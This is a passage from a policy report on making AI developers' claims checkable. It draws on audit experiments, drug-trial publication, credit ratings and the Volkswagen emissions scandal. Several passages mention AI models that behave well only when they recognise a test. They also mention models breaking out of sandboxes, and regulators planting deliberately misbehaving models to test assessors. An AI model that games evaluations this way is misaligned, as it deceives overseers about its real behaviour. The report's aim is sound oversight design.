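Feedback did not solve this problem, though it had solved the problem with silence. Receivers improved somewhat, but senders with low numbers were still sending long reports in the last ten rounds.

This is a concern for disclosure laws because mandatory documents are often long. Jin and colleagues mention that General Electric's annual report for 2014 ran to 257 pages. A reader of a long system card may know that developers hide bad results and still trust their own reading of a dense table too much.

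But the experiment probably exaggerates the danger for AI. Each receiver worked alone for a minute, whereas a specialist can spend a week on a system card and publish a summary for everyone else. Even so, most receivers got the sum right, and the median guess was correct for every secret number. Also, the extra numbers in the experiment were useless, while the details of an AI test help outsiders repeat it. A limit on length would therefore remove some of the information independent testers need.

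A better rule would standardize the format of the most important figures and place the details after them. The United States did something similar for mortgages in 2015, when it merged several disclosures into forms with standard content and layout. For a benchmark score, the standard figures could include the average over all runs, the number of runs and attempts, the version tested and the number of tasks dropped.

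### Choosing AI systems by their labels

Erlei and colleagues tested how people use disclosed information about AI. They recruited 330 participants online and gave each of them 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for every correct answer.

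Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. A new set of ten appeared after each decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

Groups also differed in what they could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they saw each system's accuracy on an earlier test. All good systems had high accuracy, but so did a third of the poor ones, which then failed on the participant's task because their training data was bad. With full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of the training data, which was enough to identify a good system with certainty.

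The set-up determines how useful the accuracy label could be. For comparison, the researchers expected participants to get about 55% right on their own.

| Poor systems out of ten | Chance of a correct answer from a system picked at random | Chance of a correct answer from a system with a high accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

When six of the ten systems are poor, the label makes delegation worthwhile, which it otherwise would not be. When nine are poor, participants should ignore the label and decide for themselves.

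Partial disclosure helped about as much as would be expected from these figures. Compared with no disclosure, participants earned about 36 more coins per ten-round task when three systems were poor and 24 more when six were poor. Each gain is worth roughly one extra correct answer. When nine were poor, the gain was eight coins and not statistically significant. Participants did not delegate more often with the labels, but they picked better systems when they delegated.

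Participants without any disclosure learned after every decision whether it had been correct, but this experience was a poor substitute for labels. After 30 rounds they had learned little about the market, overestimating the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimating it when there were many.

Under full disclosure, participants could pick a system that was right 90% of the time, but surprisingly they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They lost an average of 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected from always delegating to a good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as reasons, but did not measure any of them. Only 30 people were in this group, and all of them faced a market where nine of the ten systems were poor, so the experiment can't show how full disclosure would work in a market with more good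 systems.

All the disclosed information was true by design, and no seller chose what to publish. The experiment therefore tests how well people use accurate information, but cannot show whether a disclosure rule would make developers honest.

The same set-up can be used to work out the effect of dishonesty. Suppose six of the ten systems are poor, and more of them get a high accuracy label. If all six do, a labelled system is no better than one picked at random, and a participant who trusts the label will be right 45% of the time instead of 65%. Once more than about 58% of poor systems have the label, people who trust it do worse than if they had relied on their own judgement. Partial disclosure is therefore useful when some labels mislead, but harmful if inflation is common and readers don't adjust.

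### Factories that chose their own auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed how auditors were hired, paid and monitored.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report the readings to the plant and the regulator.

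Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and prices suggest that they did. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

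The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random 233 of them entered the new system, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- *Central payment.* A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported. Plants under the old system said they paid 24,000 on average.
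- *Back-checks.* Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. They measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

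Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. The auditors there had not expected back-checks, so the visits showed how accurate ordinary audits were.

### More truthful audits and less pollution

Audits under the old system were very inaccurate. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and placed 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants measured, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

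The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Who chose, paid and checked the auditors mattered more than which firm did the audit. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firm reported compliance much less often for plants in the new system, so the result does not seem to come from the new system attracting better auditors.

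About six months after the last audits, a survey of all the plants found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among those in the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of this size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

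The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was much more likely to take severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so they carried on as before.

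In each of the two years, about 30% of plants in the new system failed to submit an audit report, and the rate under the old system was not significantly different. Changing auditors' incentives made the reports more truthful but did not appear to make plants more likely to submit them. An AI assessment scheme would similarly need a separate penalty for developers that avoid assessment.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost around $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was around $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. They also warn that the results could weaken after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

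### Which changes mattered

Random assignment, central payment, higher pay and back-checks all started together at every plant in the new system, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The researchers did not have enough plants to test each one separately.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random.

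Each change probably depended on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or accept a bribe from the plant. Back-checks would achieve less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest change could therefore get very little of the benefit.

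Gujarat's old audit system failed even though it certified auditors, limited how long they could stay with a plant, and could take away their licences. An AI law that relies on similar safeguards would repeat that design if it let developers choose and pay their assessors.

### Applying the design to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that all third-party audit markets have the same basic conflict of interest, but they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The changes to how auditors are hired and paid should transfer to AI more easily than the back-checks would.

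Central payment is simple to arrange, for instance through a levy on developers, and Illinois already has rules on auditor pay. Assessors that depend on the developer for access as well as fees would also need guaranteed access.

Random assignment is harder for AI because few assessors are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model's internal records, and some of them may have ties to a particular developer. A new assessor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields such as financial auditing, which would also make sense for AI.

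Back-checks work well for benchmark scores, because a second laboratory can run the same tasks on the same version of the model. This is in one way easier than checking a factory, since a saved model doesn't change from week to week. The regulator would have to allow for chance variation between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of three points, two honest runs will differ by more than eight points about one time in 20. If both laboratories average ten runs, that threshold falls to less than three points, so even fairly small exaggerations would stand out.

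A regulator would need to check a higher proportion of results than in Gujarat. An auditor that submits ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, has an 89% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an AI assessor that reviews two models a year would have only a 36% chance. With so few assessments, the regulator could check most or all of them.

Claims that a model's risk is low are much harder to back-check, because there is no easy, agreed way to measure the true risk. In Gujarat, everyone accepted that particle concentration was the right thing to measure, and an engineering college could measure it in a day. No instrument measures the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. If two careful assessors disagree about that probability, a regulator can't tell which is wrong, or whether either was dishonest.

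Paying assessors for accuracy could even do harm here. An assessor whose bonus depends on matching a second assessor will try to predict what the second will say. The safest prediction is usually the conventional view, so an assessor who finds an unusual problem would risk losing money by reporting it.

Two assessors can also agree because they both miss the same problem. The Gujarat back-checks used the same methods as the audits, so they could reveal invented readings but not a flaw in the methods. Similarly, if an AI model behaves well because it recognises a test, a second laboratory that runs the same test will get the same reassuring result.

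Part of a safety claim can still be back-checked. A low-risk rating usually depends on measurements, such as how often a model broke out of a sandbox, and a second team can repeat them. The second team can also check whether the first assessor examined the logs it cites. These checks would catch false figures and careless work, but the final judgement would remain a matter of opinion.

A regulator could also test assessors on cases where it already knows the truth. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For example, the regulator could give assessors a model it had trained to misbehave in a particular way, or a set of test records from which it had removed some bad results. It could then check whether an assessor found and reported the planted problem, without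 anyone having to agree on the model's overall risk. The method works only if assessors cannot tell planted cases from real ones, and it does little to test whether they would find dangers that the regulator has not thought of.

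## The record in medicine, credit ratings and car emissions

Drug companies, bond issuers and carmakers make claims that outsiders check, and researchers have compared some of those claims with a better measure. For drugs, the better measure is the regulator's complete set of trial results. For bonds, it is a second agency's rating of the same bond, or whether the borrower later defaulted. For cars, it is how much fuel they burn and what they emit on ordinary roads. These comparisons involve real firms with a lot of money at stake, but they are harder to interpret than laboratory experiments because several things usually changed at once.

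### Antidepressant trials in journals and in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't hide the trial or switch the outcome it set out to measure. Medical journals, where doctors read about drugs, made no such demands until the mid-2000s.

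*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues, compares the two records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's view | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

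Of the 51 published trials, 48, or 94%, appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials, or 51%, were positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did, and between 11% and 69% more effective for individual drugs. The researchers could not tell how much of this was the companies' fault, because journal editors may have rejected some of the negative papers.

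The FDA knew about the negative trials, and the researchers took their data from its reviews. The journals still gave doctors an inflated picture, because few doctors read FDA reviews. An AI regulator could likewise receive a full and accurate assessment while customers kept reading the developer's system card. Someone has to compare the public claim with the full record and publish the differences.

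Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals reported seven accurately, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published, and the last two appeared only in a joint analysis that handled dropouts differently from the original plan and reported a significant benefit. That paper did disclose that each trial had failed separately, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

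The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved.

Between the two groups of drugs, leading journals began to require that researchers enter a trial in a public registry before it starts, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. The newer trials suggest that this helped. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a registry number, and journals reported six of those accurately. Of the seven without a number, journals reported one accurately and never published the other six. Every trial with a registry number was published. But the numbers are small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so one company's habits may explain much of the pattern. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but that lawsuits and bad publicity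 might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

### Naming the outcome before the result is known

The best-known evidence for registration comes from trials of heart treatments. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

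All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Registration required researchers to name their primary outcome, the one result by which readers should judge the treatment. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify one.

A trial that measures many outcomes can appear to succeed by luck. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly beneficial on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. With 20, it is about 40%. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, which lowers these figures, but a researcher who picks the main outcome afterwards still has a much better chance of reporting a benefit than one who picks it in advance.

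Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the share of successful trials might have been about the same as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline. Every later trial was registered and no earlier trial was, so they can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Improvements in ordinary heart care left new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Placebo use barely changed, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation for the decline.

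The decline is just as steep even without the many early trials that had easier targets, such as lower blood pressure or less narrowing of the arteries. Among trials whose main outcome was illness or death, successes fell from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

The timing of registration is a bigger weakness. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 registered trials had started before then. Their researchers must have registered partway through, so they could still have chosen a favourable outcome if they had already seen the results.

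Still, the study supports one kind of disclosure, a public commitment made before the result is known. A duty to publish results afterwards would not have the same effect, because a researcher can publish every number accurately and still put the most flattering one in the headline. If the primary outcome is on a public registry, any reader can see whether the researcher switched it, without needing the raw data. Registration does not catch invented data or stop researchers from registering an easy outcome.

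An AI developer could similarly register its benchmarks, model version, number of runs, number of attempts per task and scoring rules before testing. It would then have to secretly break its registered plan to run a benchmark ten times and present the best score as the only one.

Secret testing is much easier with AI than with drugs. A large drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and thousands of patients. An AI developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and register the test the next morning. A registration rule for AI would therefore have to require either access to computing logs or registration before the final version of the model exists.

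### A reporting duty with almost no penalties

US law also requires many trial sponsors to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing, but compliance is poor. In April, the FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the site, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. Other sponsors post their results late. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* mentions an analysis in which as many as 59% of covered trials missed the deadline. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, also found that studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 took more than a year on average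 to post results.

The law allows fines, but sponsors have had little reason to fear them. According to Turner and colleagues, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines by 2022 but had not done so. In mid-2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of violations showed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more notices in October.

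TranspariMED, which campaigns for full reporting, blames much of this on how the law was drafted. FDA staff have to search the files on each trial to find out whether the duty applies to it. A disclosure law for AI could avoid this with a simple test of who must report, such as a published list of covered models.

Even so, sponsors have posted results for at least 70% of the covered trials, though they face almost no risk of a fine. They may comply out of habit, professional norms or fear of embarrassment. But a sponsor with a seriously damaging result has the strongest reason to withhold it, so the missing 20–30% probably include a disproportionate share of such results.

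### Bond ratings after borrowers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Because both agencies rated many of the same bonds, researchers had a good way to compare ratings paid for by issuers with ratings paid for by investors during those four years.

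Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase occurred only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer was likely to pay a high fee or had more to gain from a better grade.

The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category according to the researchers' summary (2011). That was enough to lower a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The effect was much less dramatic than the auditors' false reporting in Gujarat. Rating agencies sell to many issuers over many years, and investors can eventually see which bonds default, so an agency has a reputation to lose.

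The comparison also can't show which agency was right. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, in which case its later, higher ratings were more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this view. It found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults, and attributes this to paying clients sharing more confidential information with the agency.

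A rater that depends on the borrower may both learn more about it and give it the benefit of the doubt. AI assessors face the same trade-off, since a developer is likely to show more to an assessor it chose. A legal right of access could give assessors the information without making them depend on the developer's goodwill.

The evidence on competition between rating agencies is less encouraging. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, and predicted defaults less well, as their competitor Fitch gained market share. This fits the theoretical prediction that having more raters makes it easier for issuers to shop for a good rating.

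#### When investors want high ratings too

Having someone other than the issuer pay for a rating does not always prevent bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants acting as raters tended to favour the rating that suited their investor client. They did this less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

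US life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and regulators judge the risk mainly from credit ratings. Insurers can therefore save money by buying risky bonds with high ratings. Many now use private ratings, which the rating agency discloses only to the party that pays for them. Insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold after regulators proposed new capital rules in 2017, and reached $478 billion in 2025.

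Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, found that insurers facing larger increases in required capital turned to private ratings more than others did. Privately rated bonds were also more likely to default than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The difference equaled about one notch, the smallest step on the rating scale, and about three notches among bonds rated as relatively safe. Privately rated bonds also paid noticeably higher interest, but part of that compensated investors for the bonds being hard to sell, which a rating does not measure.

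There is dispute over how much private credit ratings are inflated. A Columbia study concluded that inflated ratings are masking credit risk, according to Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). The rating agency KBRA, which has a commercial interest in the matter, questions the study's methods in *Private Credit*.

The Royal Gazette reports that insurance regulators compared private ratings of 109 securities with the ratings their own staff had given earlier, and found that the private ratings were three notches higher on average. The regulators retracted the comparison after the industry objected. A regulator that rechecks AI assessors' work should expect similar pressure, and a legal duty to publish the results would make it harder to give in.

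Insurers pay for these ratings, so the agency does not depend on the company that issues the bond. But the insurer also wants a high grade, and nobody else sees the result. The same could happen in AI if a large customer commissioned a private assessment to meet its own rules for deploying a model. The customer would want a pass as much as the developer would. Who gains from a good result therefore matters more than who made the product when deciding who should pay for an assessment.

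### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

In the European Union, a new car's official fuel consumption comes from a laboratory test in which the car drives on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Anyone can check the figure by recording how much fuel the car uses on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, found that in 2001 European cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the official test, and that in 2015 they used about 42% more. A car officially rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would therefore have used about 5.5 litres in 2001 and 7.1 in 2015.

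In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) used fuel-card records from the Netherlands to study the gap between cars' official and on-road fuel consumption. The gap grew sharply after the EU moved to limit the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, as measured by the official test. Carmakers had probably begun to optimise for the test, since driving habits are unlikely to have changed so much in so few years. AI developers can tune models to benchmarks in much the same way.

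Much of this was legal. Carmakers could improve their results by pumping up the tyres, taping over gaps in the bodywork and choosing a favourable temperature. The laboratory's reading could be accurate and still be a poor guide to emissions in ordinary driving. An auditor who only checked that the carmaker had followed the procedure would have approved the result.

Reynaert and Sallee estimate that car buyers probably gained overall from the gaming. Gaming was cheaper than improving the engine, and the savings lowered car prices by more than the misleading figures cost buyers. Most of the harm therefore fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. Inflated AI safety claims could have a similar effect if customers get a cheaper model while the public bears the added risk. Customers would then have little reason to demand better checks, which strengthens the case for a legal requirement.

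The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, which narrowed the gap between official and actual emissions, and later required new cars to record their fuel use on the road. Using these records, the European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times the official figure, largely because the test assumed that drivers would charge the battery far more often than they did.

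### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official certification in the United States even though they emitted far more nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, than the law allowed. Carmakers run most of the certification tests themselves, and the regulator repeats only some of them. Repeating more of them would not have exposed the excess emissions, because the cars' software detected the standard test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on.

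The ICCT paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars with portable equipment on roads in California and beyond. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers had them tested on rollers in a regulator's laboratory. The researchers had no access to the cars' software and were not looking for fraud, but the difference between the laboratory and road results showed that something was wrong.

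The researchers who found the high emissions could not show what caused them. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. Californian regulators retested the cars and found that they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

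Exposing Volkswagen therefore required both an independent measurement under conditions the company did not control and a regulator with the power to block sales. The university's report alone might have led only to the recall.

For an AI model that recognises tests, the equivalent of the road test would be to measure its behaviour in ordinary use, while protecting users' privacy, or to build tests that it cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

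### Public or private auditors

The three industries gave their checkers very different positions.

| Checker | What it could see | Who paid | What was fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviewers | The plan and full results of every trial needed for approval | Taxpayers, and companies through fees set by law | The main outcome of each trial |
| Bond rating agencies since the 1970s | Public accounts and whatever else the issuer shares | Usually the issuer | The rating scale, but not the judgement behind each grade |
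| Car certification authorities | Results of the official laboratory test | Carmakers, through fees and testing costs | The whole test procedure |
| West Virginia University | Exhaust from ordinary cars on the road | A nonprofit | The legal limit, but not the driving conditions |

Setting a trial plan in advance helped in medicine because it limits which results a drug company can choose to report after seeing them. With cars, fixing the official driving test in advance backfired because carmakers knew exactly which conditions to prepare for. AI rules could make developers commit publicly to which results they will report, while assessors keep the test questions secret and change them often.

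*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, financial reporting and medical software, to work out who should audit advanced AI. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe and uncertain, claims are costly to verify, the information is sensitive and a few firms dominate the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence themselves and oversee other auditors.

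For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could examine a developer's governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. They reason that public bodies are usually more independent and can handle secrets more easily, while private firms can hire and adapt faster.

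This is a sensible division of work, but the comparison is only modest evidence for it. Stein and colleagues describe how industries arrange their audits but do not measure whether those arrangements work. They assume that an arrangement works well when it suits the industry's conditions. Some of their measures are also rough, such as using the number of news search results to estimate public concern about an industry's risks.

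Public authorities can fail too. They certified cars in both the United States and Europe, and neither system caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. European carmakers could also choose which country's authority would approve a car, much as bond issuers choose among private rating agencies. But in the Gujarat experiment, private auditors became far more truthful once the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them. Whether an auditor is public or private seems to matter less than who chooses it, who pays it and whether anyone checks its work.

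Public bodies also need enough staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, comparable to the numbers in nuclear safety and the life sciences. A small agency with strong legal powers could still accept developers' reports because it lacks the people to test them.

### Where AI differs

AI models change much faster than drugs or cars. The chemical in an antidepressant stays the same for decades, so a trial from 1995 is still evidence about the pill sold today. A developer can change a model, its safeguards or the surrounding software at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions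 change.

Slow enforcement is a bigger problem for AI than for cars. When Volkswagen confessed, about 16 months after the West Virginia results, the same models were still on sale. An AI developer could release several new models in that time, so correcting a claim about the first would matter little to customers. Penalties for past claims could still deter the developer from inflating the next one.

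AI also lacks settled standards for many tests, especially safety tests. If a law required one specific test now, developers might soon be reporting high scores on something that no longer mattered. Europe kept essentially the same car emissions test from the 1990s until 2017, long after its weaknesses were well known.

A registry for AI tests could allow for this by letting developers amend their plans. Drug researchers can change a ClinicalTrials.gov entry, and the site keeps the earlier versions, so readers can see whether the main outcome changed and when. An AI developer that found a flaw in a registered benchmark could likewise replace the benchmark, give a dated explanation, and publish any results it already had.

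## What developers' published reports let an outsider check

People who want to judge an AI model usually have only the developer's own documents. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to assess whether a reader could validate each claim with only the information released alongside it. About 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable.

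The other claims may still be true. Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. Even if the sample were random, the share among all the claims developers publish could plausibly be from 13% to 33%.

### How often readers can check a claim

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study with a looser test, gives a somewhat higher figure. It graded 412 claims on a three-point scale and found 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. These results don't describe developers' own documents alone, because the sample combined 68 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, with 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests other organisations' models.

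*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible, because developers withhold the material needed to evaluate them. Mahule's results fit this argument, though safety claims may also score badly because they are harder to quantify.

Narrow numerical claims seem easier to check. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that a compressed model performs as well as the larger original. Of 16 eligible claims, 11 came with enough information for a statistical assessment. Four others lacked essential information, such as the sample size or the baseline, or gave the main evidence only as a chart image. Two of those four are among the most-cited results in the field, so other researchers evidently relied on results they could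 not check.

Studies like these can underestimate disclosure if they cover too few documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) searched for 20 kinds of information about the ethical sourcing of code-generating models. Model cards alone had no evidence on 55% of the items, but adding technical papers and other documents reduced this to 34%. Some claims that failed Chaudhury's test might pass if the reader searched the developer's other publications. Most customers won't do that, so the stricter test is still a fair measure of what they can check.

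### Working through one claim

Chaudhury found three main reasons claims fail: ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and lack of access to the evaluation's context. All three could affect a hypothetical system card that says, "The model performs below human experts on ProtocolQA, so it adds little to the risk of biological misuse." ProtocolQA is a real benchmark of questions about laboratory protocols.

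A claim that a model performs "below human experts" is ambiguous because "human experts" could mean graduate students or experienced specialists, and "below" could refer to their average score or their best. A reader who had the model and the questions still wouldn't know which result would prove the claim wrong.

The description of the test might also omit changes to the benchmark. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that OpenAI tested its o3 model on a modified version of ProtocolQA, with open-ended questions in place of multiple-choice ones. OpenAI explained that this made the test harder and more realistic, which is a good reason. But a harder test also lowers the score, and a lower score on a dangerous ability makes the model look safer.

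Suppose the model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options per question, it will score about 55% on the multiple-choice version, since it guesses a quarter of the remaining 60% correctly. It will score about 40% on the open-ended version. If experts averaged 50% on the multiple-choice version, comparing that with the model's open-ended score would put the model ten points behind, even though it scored five points higher than they did on the same test. Readers therefore need to know which version the experts took.

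Finally, an outsider may not have the modified questions, the grading instructions or the version of the model that the developer tested. If the developer tested a version without safeguards, members of the public can't repeat the test on the released model, which may refuse to answer. Clearer writing would fix the first problem and most of the second, but fixing this third one requires the developer to give somebody access.

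### Comparisons with rival models

Developers often present a new model's scores next to those of its rivals. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, studied 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, drawn at random from 64 eligible reports and stratified by year. Developers had rerun the comparison models under a common set-up in only eight of the 40 reports. Without a common set-up, different prompts, tools or scoring rules may explain part of a new model's lead.

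The study's main question was whether developers had tested the techniques they presented as new. Of 73 such claims, 19 had a controlled comparison, in which the developer trained models with and without the technique while keeping size, data and amount of training the same. Another 20 had a comparison in which the models also differed in other ways, and 34 had no comparison. Without a controlled comparison, a developer may have a better model but be wrong about what improved it.

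Only four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run, which is understandable because training a large model twice is very expensive. Repeating a benchmark is much cheaper, so a rule requiring several benchmark runs would be easier to justify than one requiring several training runs.

Türkoğlu had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, code the reports independently. A third, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements and claims that only one of the two had listed. A script confirmed that each supporting quotation appeared in the report, but not that the model had understood it. Grok settled 33 of the 73 novelty claims, so those results depend heavily on one model's reading. Agreement was higher on whether a developer had rerun rival models, with a kappa of at least 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

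The sample also excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT. Missing details matter less for open-weight models, because readers can download and test them. To test a closed model, readers rely on the developer to keep the version that the developer tested available.

### What the Transparency Index measures

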